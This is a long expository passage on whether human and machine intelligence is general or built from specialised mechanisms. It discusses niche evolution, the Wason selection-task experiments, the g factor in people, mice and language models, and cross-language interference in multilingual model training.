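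Pinker thinks good techniques arise when people understand a problem, solve it and pass on the solution. He considers it superfluous to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what we ordinarily call history. Boyd and colleagues think that most improvements are small or accidental, and that people gradually build techniques nobody fully understands by copying those who are successful. Reimer's keel partly supports both views, because he reasoned by analogy from ships' rudders, but embarrassment determined where the keel went in the version that worked.

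The evidence from lost tools seems to me to refute the idea that individual intelligence is enough, but Pinker did not hold that idea. The evidence also doesn't show how much reasoning went into the tools. The cultural school has the better case on the narrower question of why humans live in so many habitats when other clever animals do not. Intelligence increases by degrees from opossums to monkeys to chimpanzees without a matching increase in range, whereas humans have far more cumulative culture than any other species.

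Neither account explains much about timing. Other researchers have suggested that the unstable climate of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages, drove the evolution of human anatomy and thought. This would fit the general finding that learning is advantageous when conditions change too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. But Richerson and Boyd complain in *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* that the hypothesis does not specify how the fluctuations produced these effects. The same climate affected many species that never developed human abilities.

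### A generalist species made of local specialists

Generalists are often mediocre in every habitat they occupy. Humans largely avoid this because no one person needs the skills for every habitat. *Defining the ‘generalist specialist’ niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens* (Roberts and Stewart, 2018) describes a species with the range of a generalist whose local groups specialise, for instance as mammoth hunters in the far north or foragers in mountain rainforest. An adult mammoth hunter would do badly in the rainforest, but a sibling raised among rainforest foragers would do as well as any of them.

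Earlier human species also travelled far. *Homo erectus* had reached Spain, China and Indonesia by a million years ago. But Roberts and Stewart found that these groups kept to mixtures of forest and grassland, according to *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History. Roberts and Stewart reached a similar conclusion about Neanderthals, whom others had seen as specialists in the cold. *Homo sapiens* was living at higher elevations than its relatives by 80,000 to 50,000 years ago, and rapidly colonising rainforests and the far north by at least 45,000 years ago.

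Stewart thinks that sharing food with people outside the family, long-distance exchange and ritual ties helped groups through local changes in climate and allowed them to replace other human species. According to *Homo sapiens*, a University of Michigan news release, he also thinks that most major advances in thinking had probably already occurred in the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals. If so, something other than raw intelligence must account for the later spread of modern humans, and accumulated culture is an obvious candidate. But it is hard to tell from stone tools and skulls how well an extinct species could think.

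Roberts and Stewart call their proposal hypothetical and say that evidence of other human species in extreme environments could disprove it. Researchers reported such evidence in 2019, when they identified a jawbone from a cave more than 3,000 metres up on the Tibetan Plateau as that of a Denisovan, a relative of the Neanderthals. They dated it to at least 160,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* was therefore not the only human species to live at high altitude. But no other human species is known to have occupied the full range of mountains, deserts, rainforest and the Arctic, so the find does not disprove the proposal as a claim about that whole range.

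### Niches that humans made

No specialist had evolved to do chemical engineering, one of Dai's examples, because there was no chemical industry. Many biologists think that organisms partly build their niches. Beavers, for instance, made ponds and then evolved further adaptations to life in them. People do this on a far larger scale, and each new trade tends to create others. Guns gave Greenland's kayak hunters a new steering problem, and a refinery creates work for people who inspect pipes and design valves.

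No specialist occupied niches such as chemical engineering before humans did, and none has had time to evolve since, because the field is less than two centuries old. This is probably the best explanation for most modern occupations. People also design jobs for other people. A refinery has gauges at eye level and instructions in a human language, so it is unsurprising that humans can work there.

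The explanation fails for niches that existed before humans, such as hunting seals or living in rainforest. It also leaves a puzzle that troubled Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace wrote that hunter-gatherers have brains very nearly as good as a philosopher's, yet have no use for philosophy. He concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution.

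Pinker replies that people are naturally bad at science, and learn it by extending ideas that evolved for other purposes. Ordinary language often extends ideas in the same way. We say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, but also that a light "goes" from green to red, and a meeting from three o'clock to four. Children extend the pattern in ways they cannot have memorised, as when one asked to have some reading "behind" dinner. To learn chemistry, a student has to stop thinking of a substance as having an inner essence and picture it as a collection of tiny objects that join together. The student can then use intuitions about solid objects to understand some of the chemistry.

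This is a plausible account of how foragers' minds could do new jobs, though the evidence from language is indirect. It shows that people readily connect abstract ideas with physical ones, but it is much weaker evidence that they need to do so to learn chemistry.

### Rivalry between humans

Armstrong suggested that humans are in a Red Queen race with one another. In such a race, being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours helps in alliances, trade or deception, even if it yields no extra food. Because the neighbours keep catching up, the demand for intelligence need never level off, as it might for an animal whose only problem was cracking nuts.

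Social competition could explain how a generalist became able to take the free niches, though it cannot explain why they were free. A general learner has to evolve through small steps that each bring some benefit, and every step could have helped individuals compete socially long before anyone tried to live in the Arctic. The ability to take the free niches would then be a by-product of that competition.

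In support, Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which primate species with larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain. They add that we can't tell from these correlations which mental skills the extra neocortex provides. Meat-eating also correlates with intelligence, so group life may be only part of the cause. The social explanation would be much less plausible if intelligence correlated closely with diet and had no separate connection with social life. It also needs a further step, because an animal selected only for outwitting its neighbours might become very good at that but no better than a chimpanzee at making tools.

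### Only some planets have anyone to ask

Only a creature like a human could ask Dai's question, so nobody would ask it on a planet where specialists had filled every niche and kept out all generalists. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses this kind of selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who looks into their own planet's history will find that intelligence evolved there.

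This affects what we can conclude from the human case, but it doesn't explain why any particular niche was free. One successful generalist is enough to refute the claim that specialists always hold every niche, so Dai's question is still a good objection to that claim. But we can't estimate how often generalists succeed from a single case that we were bound to observe.

The timing of events on Earth is a poor guide as well. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and whose attempts we hear about only if they succeed. Suppose one lock takes an hour on average and another takes 100 hours. In the successful attempts, both locks will have taken similar times, so we could not tell from those times how lucky the person had been with the harder one.

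Other evidence avoids this problem. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use, although the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Observers had to find their own intelligent lineage on their planet, but not several others. Shulman and Bostrom also calculate from models like Hanson's that, with high confidence, at most one extremely improbable step has occurred since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. Both findings count against the idea that human intelligence needed a long series of lucky accidents, but not against the idea that it needed one or two.

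They also make a point that helps answer Armstrong's objection that general intelligence is rare among animals. Humans have wiped out their closest relatives and now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool user. If the first species to arrive usually shuts out the rest, an intelligent species will usually be alone on its planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

### A general mind or a general population

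The cultural explanation requires the least ability from each individual. A population can acquire the skills for almost any habitat if its members copy well, choose good models and occasionally make small improvements. The ability to learn from others could be a narrow specialisation, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, and still produce a generalist species. That is enough for the "generalist specialist" account, because each person has to learn only one of the species' many ways of life.

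Pinker's explanation requires individuals who can solve problems that neither they nor their ancestors have met. He attributes this ability to separate intuitive theories of objects, living things and minds, which people can combine and extend by analogy, rather than to a single all-purpose faculty. People who enter a new trade need a similar ability, especially the first, who have nobody to copy.

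The difficulty of discovery can explain the free niches as long as something finds new methods faster than natural selection does, whether that is one person or a thousand years of tradition. Rivalry could produce either a general reasoner or a purely social one, and the selection effect is compatible with any kind of mind. The free niches are therefore good evidence that humans as a species are generalists, but they don't show whether each human has a general faculty.

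## Is the human mind one general ability or many special ones?

Humans live almost everywhere, and their minds may have one general ability or a great many special ones. Psychologists have two kinds of evidence on this question, which people often confuse. Studies of reasoning, infancy and brain damage bear on how a mind is built, while correlations between test scores bear on why some people do better than others.

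A comparison with cars shows why correlations between people's test scores don't settle whether the mind has one general mechanism. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and headlights than cheap ones, so the scores of these parts would correlate across a car park. Yet no car has a general part that does both the braking and the lighting. If every car came off one production line, the scores would hardly vary and there would be nothing to correlate, however the cars worked.

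### The argument for modules

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby are the best-known defenders of the view that the human mind consists largely of modules, mechanisms that each handle one kind of problem. They set out the case in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002). They agree with the psychologist William James that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, and they reject the idea that people became flexible by replacing instinct with general reasoning.

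Cosmides and Tooby argue that a general mechanism has no way to learn what counts as success. If an engineer built a model woman with only the standards people use for choosing food, she would pick a pizza as her partner. Experience often can't supply the right standard either. For example, the children of siblings are more likely to be unhealthy, but someone would have to follow many families for a generation to discover this. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs at least one separate program for each kind of problem with its own standard of success, and they think there are hundreds or even thousands of these.

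They also argue that a general mechanism faces too many possibilities. If a plan has 12 steps with ten options at each, there are a trillion possible plans. A module built to consider only the two worthwhile options at each step leaves 4,096.

Cosmides and Tooby's argument about success shows that people need many inborn goals, but it proves less than they want because a single learning mechanism could serve all of those goals. Hunger, pain and affection could each mark different outcomes as good or bad, and the mechanism could learn how to reach the good ones.

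The argument about possibilities is strong against blind search, which was also the target of Szabo's argument about running time. But Cosmides and Tooby say that every small gain in generality exponentially increases the computation needed. That claim is too strong, because SAT solvers and general sorting programs are broad and still fast enough for everyday use.

Infants provide better support. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards a pattern that looks like a face, but not towards a scrambled version of it. At two and a half months, babies look surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Babies this young have had little time to learn about faces or objects, so they probably start with some knowledge of both.

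Some people also lack one ability while keeping others. One test uses a picture of a boy called Charlie looking at one of four sweets. Most three-year-olds say that Charlie wants that sweet. Some autistic people with normal IQs can say which sweet he is looking at, but can only guess which one he wants. By contrast, adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are good at judging what others think but find simple spatial tasks very hard.

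This is good evidence that the two abilities depend on partly separate mechanisms, but not that each mechanism evolved for its task. Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to read while sparing speech and most of vision, yet writing is far too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved. People evidently develop some specialised mechanisms by learning.

### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

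Cosmides and Tooby accept that people can solve new problems. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, the ability of a system to solve a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to make up solutions to new ones. A bison uses dedicated intelligence to find good grass, while a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa uses improvisational intelligence to tip arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Humans have no instinct for putting beetle poison on arrows, so the method must rely on facts that hold only in some places and at some times.

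People can exploit situations that have never occurred before. Cosmides and Tooby call this ability an enigma, because natural selection can build a mechanism only for situations that recur over many generations. They admit that nobody can fully explain how the ability could evolve, and they offer three partial answers.

The simplest way to get general ability is to bundle many specialised mechanisms together, because each one widens the range of problems the whole can handle. General methods of inference can then work inside the bundle, where the specialised mechanisms limit the number of possibilities.

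A new situation may also be a new combination of familiar elements. A hunter can think of another man as a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son or a person with plans of his own, and each description lets him use different knowledge. There are 1,140 possible combinations of three from 20 such categories, and 1,330 from 21.

Finally, people need to keep track of where a piece of information applies. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here but fatally wrong three miles away. Bo's belief that his arrows are at the camp predicts where he will look, even if somebody has stolen them. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind attaches labels such as "here" or "Bo believes" to information, to avoid using it where it would do harm. They call this system a scope syntax.

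On this account, people are generalists because they have so many specialised mechanisms and can combine them. Szabo similarly describes humans as collections of special-purpose techniques, but the account doesn't support his forecast about competition. If people can combine their mechanisms to solve new problems, a rival has to outperform the whole combination on those problems, not just one mechanism on an old problem.

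### The four-card experiments

The most famous evidence for a particular module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Suppose the rule is "if a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping". Each of four cards describes one person, with their occupation on one side and whether they enjoy camping on the other. The visible sides read "biologist", "chemist", "enjoys camping" and "does not enjoy camping". Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether any of these people breaks the rule?

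Only a biologist who dislikes camping would break the rule, so the answer is the first and last cards. Between 5 and 30 per cent of people get this right. People do no better with rules about everyday things, such as what they drink with their cereal.

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) argued that people do much better when the rule is a bargain and breaking it means cheating. In one story, the men of an imaginary tribe may eat cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, only if they have a facial tattoo. The correct cards to turn over are those for the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. With rules of this kind, 65 to 80 per cent of people choose correctly, even when the bargain is unfamiliar.

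Cosmides argues that cooperation could not have evolved unless people could spot those who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it, so natural selection produced a mechanism for detecting them. The mechanism does not follow ordinary logic. If the rule is "if a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root", the logical answer is to check the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava root, but people still look for the cheat, who would be a man eating cassava root without a tattoo.

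According to a rival theory, people have a general scheme for reasoning about permission, which covers bargains, office procedures and table manners. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) tested this theory in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*. Each participant saw one rule, and every rule allowed somebody to do something only if a condition was met. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the right cards.

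| Rule | Situation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wear a red rock on your ankle | When going out at night | 80 |
| Wear a red rock on your ankle | When staying at home at night | 52 |
| Wear a red rock on your ankle | When taking out the rubbish | 44 |
| Get a manager's signature | For a sale of more than $30 | 72 |
| Get a manager's signature | For a blue inventory form | 48 |
| Live in the town to attend its good school | Mothers handling their own children's forms may cheat | 68 |
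| Live in the town to attend its good school | Angry volunteers may break the rule to embarrass their boss | 45 |
| Live in the town to attend its good school | Absent-minded volunteers may make mistakes | 27 |

The school results are the most impressive because the rule never changes. A mechanism for detecting untrustworthy people would need to distinguish a cheat from someone who misfiles a form, whereas a permission schema would not.

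The other results are less clear. Each version of the red rock rule had 25 participants, so the gap between going out and staying at home is only seven people. Even when a rule offered no benefit to steal, people answered correctly more often than the 5 to 30 per cent usual for descriptive rules. Something other than cheating seems to help people reason about rules on what they may do.

Scores on the rubbish rule also rose from 44 to 72 per cent when the story presented the rock as protection from danger. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a second module, for hazards. They cite brain damage that impaired reasoning about exchange but spared reasoning about precautions, which is better evidence for a separate module than a similar rise in scores.

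### Other explanations of the same results

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed in 1995 that people hardly reason about the cards. They suggested that people understand the rule as they would any remark, and pick the cards that seem relevant to it. For example, "If it is real champagne, then it is expensive" is a natural answer to someone who wants to buy cheap champagne. It brings to mind cheap champagne, the exception to the rule, so the listener would correctly check the bottles of champagne and the cheap bottles. Most rules in the experiments don't bring their exceptions to mind.

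This led to a way of making the puzzle easy without any cheating, which Sperber and Girotto (2002) describe in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* The prince of an imaginary country boasts that everyone of working age there has a job. Exceptions to his claim have a familiar name, unemployment, and 70 per cent of people picked the right cards. When the prince said instead that everybody over 65 is without a job, only 25 per cent did. People could have caught the prince saying something false in both versions, so a talent for catching liars doesn't explain the difference.

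The recipe can also make a rule about permission difficult. In another experiment, the rule was that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent of people chose correctly. When people read that the rule had lapsed and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose correctly, and most looked for travellers who had followed the rule.

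Cosmides's group replied that a specialised mechanism should override general comprehension whenever both apply to a problem. Sperber and Girotto think that the puzzle cannot test this, and that the theory of cheater detection therefore remains untested. They do not object to modules in general, since they think people understand each other's remarks through an evolved module too. In *A cheater-detection module?*, the anthropologist Scott Atran calls the usual interpretation of the experiments dubious.

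Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, derive relevance from something more general, the amount of information a person can expect from each card. Someone who suspects that a mushroom makes people ill will learn more by asking ill people what they ate than by asking the far larger number of healthy people, most of whom have never touched the mushroom. The equivalent choice in Wason's puzzle counts as a mistake. If this is right, people may fail the puzzle because they use a sensible general method for learning about the world, rather than because they lack a module for solving it.

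The experiments show clearly that people don't apply the same formal logic to every subject. They are much weaker evidence for a module for catching cheats, because relevance explains many of the results and can make the puzzle easy even when nobody is cheating. Defenders of the relevance explanation have more trouble with the effect of intentions, although they could say that a story about dishonest mothers brings rule-breaking to mind more readily than one about forgetful volunteers.

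### The case for general learning

Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argued in 2005 that evolutionary psychologists had neglected general mechanisms. They held that people inherit motives, such as hunger and the wish for status, and use general abilities to satisfy them in situations their ancestors never faced. These abilities include working memory (holding things in mind while using them), analogy and learning by association. A dog, for example, can learn by association that a bell means food, although bells played no part in the evolution of dogs. This view offers a natural reply to Cosmides and Tooby's point about standards of success, since the motives supply the standards.

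Animals learn some associations more easily than others. Those that feel sick tend to associate the sickness with something they recently ate, especially if it was unfamiliar. Cosmides and Tooby see such preferences as knowledge built into a specialised learner. The preferences could equally belong to a general learner that starts with some useful expectations, and the two descriptions are hard to tell apart.

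Experiments on ferrets give more direct evidence about the brain. In the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles hearing, then received signals from the eyes. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and together they formed a rough map of what the eye sees.

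A later experiment tested whether such animals could see with this part of the brain. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, then trained the ferret to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light that only the normal side could see. When shown a light that only the rewired side could see, the ferrets mostly went the way they had learned to go for a light, though they saw less sharply with the rewired side.

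So a large part of what makes visual cortex visual comes from its input. But the maps in the rewired cortex were less orderly than normal ones, which suggests that some differences between visual and auditory cortex don't depend on input. Sight and hearing may also need similar processing, such as finding patterns in signals that change over time. The ferret experiments don't show that a patch of cortex could learn grammar, or how to judge a stranger's honesty, just as easily.

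Jacob Cannell took the idea much further in a 2015 essay that described the brain as a universal learning machine. On this view, evolution supplied a powerful learning method, a rough layout and some reward signals, and people learn nearly all their specific mental skills. The cortex looks much the same throughout, as one would expect if every part used the same method. Cannell later called the success of AI the best evidence for his view, because neural networks began to match people at many tasks once engineers trained them on a scale comparable to a human upbringing.

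Another argument for this view is that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. Human DNA contains about 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or more than 10,000 per bit. This rules out a mind with every detail fixed in advance. It doesn't rule out a mind full of modules, because a short set of instructions can produce an elaborate skill, such as a spider's ability to spin a web without being taught.

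Even a "universal" learner has limits. A ferret's cortex does not learn algebra, even with extensive teaching. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that every learner needs an inductive bias, so even the brain Cannell describes must favour some patterns over others. Cannell and Cosmides disagree mainly about how much of that bias is specific to particular subjects, such as faces or bargains. The findings on infants are evidence for at least a little subject-specific knowledge, and reading is evidence that people can build new specialised skills without it.

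If Cannell is mostly right, people are the kind of learner that Dai's explanation of the free niches requires. But language and culture, which Cannell also relies on, would still have to explain why large-brained elephants and whales did not fill those niches.

### An adaptation to novelty

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposes a compromise. He accepts nearly all of the modules that Cosmides and Tooby describe, but objects that the two never explain how combining them produces general intelligence. In his theory, general intelligence is one more module, specialised for new problems.

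Kanazawa's examples are a fire started by lightning, a drought that removes every familiar food, and a flood that cuts someone off from the group. Instinct doesn't solve these problems, so people who could think were more likely to survive. Such problems were rare in the past, but today almost everything around us except other people is new, so a module that was once of minor importance is now useful nearly everywhere.

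The theory predicts that people with high general intelligence will do better at problems that are new in evolutionary terms, but no better at old ones, such as choosing a partner or detecting a cheat.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) tested the second prediction in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*. They gave 70 card puzzles about bargains, dangers and arbitrary rules to 112 students aged 16 to 18. As Cosmides would expect, the students did better and were faster with bargains and dangers. But students who did well on one kind of puzzle tended to do well on the others, and the more intelligent students were more accurate overall, including on familiar content. All the students attended a selective college, so the study provides little evidence about people with low scores.

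This counts against Kanazawa and suggests that the three kinds of puzzle share some mechanism. It doesn't rule out a module for bargains, which could raise everyone's scores equally while general abilities account for the differences between people.

Kaufman and colleagues also doubt the evolutionary story, because rare disasters affect few people, so natural selection would seldom favour those who could reason their way out of them. They find it more plausible that general intelligence evolved for any situation too complicated or unpredictable for instinct, including familiar ones such as life in a large group. The story also relies on Kanazawa's description of the Pleistocene as a time of "extraordinary constancy", but other researchers think the period's unstable climate drove the evolution of human thought.

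A more basic criticism is that Kanazawa confuses a mechanism with differences between people. Borsboom and Dolan (2006) point out in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* that psychology's evidence for general intelligence consists of such differences. Kanazawa answered that every adaptation varies, just as all humans walk on two legs but some run faster than others. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues (2011) reject this reply in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested*. Running speed also depends on lungs, muscles and training, so race times do not measure two-leggedness.

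Whether to call such a mechanism "domain-specific" matters much less, because a module that can handle any new problem is general for Szabo and Dai's purposes.

### Why test scores correlate

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists have found the same thing in many countries and with many kinds of test. They summarise this pattern with a factor called *g*, which is roughly the weighted average of the scores that best captures the differences between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

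This factor predicts success in education and at work, and even health. When researchers calculate it from two quite different sets of tests, the two versions correlate at more than 0.95. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy. Krakauer distinguishes this idea of a single cause inside the mind from the statistical pattern, which could have many causes.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, using dice, that the pattern can arise with no general ability at all. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small abilities, all unrelated to one another and all equally variable. Each test draws on 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 250. The correlation between them is the number of shared abilities divided by the number that each test uses:

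$$r = \frac{250}{500} = 0.5$$

If one test uses a fraction *p* of the abilities and another uses a fraction *q*, their scores correlate at about the square root of *pq*. Two tests that each use a tenth of the abilities would therefore correlate at only about 0.1.

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 produce a first factor that accounts for 55 per cent of the variation, which is within the usual human range. Thomson's model also explains the close agreement between different sets of tests. The total score on 20 such tests correlates at about 0.95 with the total on another 20, because each total draws on nearly all the small abilities.

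The factor could also arise as people grow up. Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help each other to develop, a model they call mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of what a teacher says about arithmetic, and learning to solve problems may help with reading. In the simplest version, with two abilities, the final levels are:

$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1$$

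Here *K* is the level that an ability would reach by itself, and *m* is how much it gains from each unit of the other ability. If the two values of *K* are unrelated and equally variable, the final levels still correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.47 when *m* is 0.25.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third model, process overlap, in 2016. Every test requires some special skills, but nearly all also require people to pay attention and keep track of what they are doing. Someone who loses track of half the questions cannot score much above 50 per cent on any test, however good their vocabulary or spatial skills. This would explain why scores on different tests tend to correlate more strongly among people who do badly, because attention more often limits their scores.

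All three models fit the basic pattern, and so does Spearman's mental energy, so we cannot infer from it whether people have a single general faculty. The pattern is some evidence against a mind made of isolated modules. If each test used only its own module, scores would be unrelated, unless something such as poor health or harmful mutations affected all the modules together. Process overlap also includes mechanisms that are general in an ordinary sense, since almost every task uses attention and working memory.

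### The same factor in animals

Some animals show a similar pattern. In a 2003 experiment, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence and found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to check what the factor measures, especially in primates. A bold or hungry animal may do better at every task with a food reward.

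The review also questions a common argument for modules. A fast, effortless skill in an adult animal can look like a module, but it may be the result of general learning when the animal was young. Reading is a human example.

The findings in mice show that the general factor has little to do with the breadth of a mind. It describes how individuals differ on the tasks a researcher chose. Mice may have it without occupying nearly as many niches as humans, so it cannot be what allowed humans to occupy so many. The results of comparisons between species, such as the tests on toddlers and chimpanzees, don't depend on the correlations within each species.

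### One factor in language models

Researchers have recently done the same calculation for language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a mental test. A single factor usually accounts for even more of the variation in scores among models than among people.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers many more models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyses the WILD dataset.

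| Analysis | Data | Share of variation on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, after allowing for release date | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD dataset | almost 70% |

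A 2024 analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar figure, about 66 per cent. But the number of factors depends on the tests and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In the WILD dataset, up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

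The caution about human scores applies even more strongly to AI models. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a set of models from several years will produce a large first factor however they work internally. In Krakauer's analysis, the first factor's share of the variance fell by 13 percentage points after he allowed for release date. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies train them with the best-known benchmarks in mind.

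Suppose a company sold a product made of ten separate programs, one for each benchmark, and improved all ten every year. Scores across the yearly versions would correlate almost perfectly, yet the product would have no general ability. Real language models are not built like this, but we can't tell that from the factor. Thomson's small abilities could also produce it. For the first factor to explain 90 per cent of the variance on five benchmarks, each benchmark would have to draw on about seven-eighths of those abilities.

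Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released after September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. In a sample that small, the first factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

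A more solid finding is that, once the general factor is removed, models that do unusually well at advanced science also tend to do well at competition mathematics, but rather worse at school arithmetic and programming. So the models have different strengths, even though overall quality accounts for most of the differences between them.

The division between general and special abilities also depends on assumptions. One method splits what each question measures into a general part and a part specific to its benchmark, and assumes that the two are unrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses this method to compare benchmarks but doubts that the assumption holds for human abilities. If special skills and general ability help each other grow, as mutualism suggests, they can't be cleanly separated. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes its analogy between models and people taking tests as mathematical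 rather than cognitive, which seems the right way to read all these studies.

### Against a single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that there is no single scale on which every mind can be placed, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and some future machine at the top. Readers may be tempted to assume such a scale if one factor captures most of the differences between models.

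To measure general intelligence with a single number, somebody would have to list all the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that any such list and weights would be arbitrary. One method might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, just as reasonable, might give a very different score. Majumdar's formula leads to a similar conclusion, because an agent's average depends on how often each kind of task comes up.

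Using humans as the standard does not remove the problem. People are bad at long calculations, cannot sense electric fields in water, and can function only in a very particular environment. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further and calls human intelligence specialised. The standard also changes, because people stopped regarding chess as a mark of intelligence once machines could play it well.

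Chilson and Schwitzgebel make two sensible points about judging AI. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but scores that correlate with other abilities in people may not do so in machines. Similarly, a machine's absurd mistake proves little about its other abilities. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as do people who fall for optical illusions.

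Their argument is weaker where it relies on the claim that mental skills correlate poorly. This is often true between species, but scores on mental tests correlate within our own species, and they correlate strongly among language models. A single score loses rather little information when it is used to compare language models on the usual benchmarks. It loses far more in a comparison between a language model, a person and a crow, because correlations within each group don't show how the groups differ.

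They also expect people to keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different designs. This doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale of intelligence. If one system does better than another at every task on a list, it scores higher overall however the tasks are weighted. The choice of weights decides which system is more intelligent only when each does better at some of the tasks.

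## General and specialised AI systems on the same tasks

Comparing a general and a specialised AI system on the same task avoids having to decide how much different kinds of task should count. But the two systems seldom have the same computing power, data or outside help. General systems have overtaken specialised ones at several tasks since 2024, usually with far larger budgets, so these wins might come from size rather than breadth. Experiments that train similar neural networks on different numbers of tasks separate the effects of size and breadth more cleanly.

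### How learning one task affects another

Learning other tasks can improve a learner's performance on a given task, which is called transfer, or worsen it, which is called interference. A small calculation shows when to expect each. Suppose a learner must estimate one number for each of two tasks, and each example gives the correct number for its task plus a random error with a variance of 1. The average of *n* examples from one task then has an expected squared error of 1/*n*.

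If the learner pools the two tasks, it has 2*n* examples but only one estimate, which lies about halfway between the two right answers. If those answers differ by *δ*, the expected squared error on each task is:

$$\frac{1}{2n} + \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

Pooling helps only if *δ*² is less than 2/*n*. If the answers differ by 0.1, pooling reduces the error from 0.02 to 0.0125 with 50 examples of each task, but triples it from 0.001 to 0.003 with 1,000. Pooling therefore helps most when the tasks are alike and examples are scarce.

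A neural network has millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps to reduce the error on the latest examples. Learning two tasks together can harm performance because the tasks share these parameters. If English text pushes a parameter up and Finnish text pushes it down, the updates partly cancel, and the parameter settles on a compromise that suits neither language. A larger network can store what the languages share in some parameters and what distinguishes them in others, so interference depends on the network's capacity as well as on how much the tasks differ.

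### Many languages in one model

Researchers can test how generality affects performance by varying the number of languages in a language model and measuring the same skill in each one. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2020 finding by Alexis Conneau and colleagues that, in a model of fixed size, languages with little text benefit from the others, especially from similar languages with plenty of text. As the number of languages grows, they start to compete for parameters, and the model gets worse at the languages with the most text. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

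Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured these effects in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To see how one language affects another, they trained a model on equal amounts of both. They then counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained only on that language did after 42 billion tokens. If it needs twice as many, the second language has made no difference, and the pair scores zero. The score is positive if it needs fewer, which indicates transfer, and negative if it needs more, which indicates interference.

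Longpre and colleagues measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so one language typically interfered with the other. English, however, was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. How much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return, so help was often one-sided.

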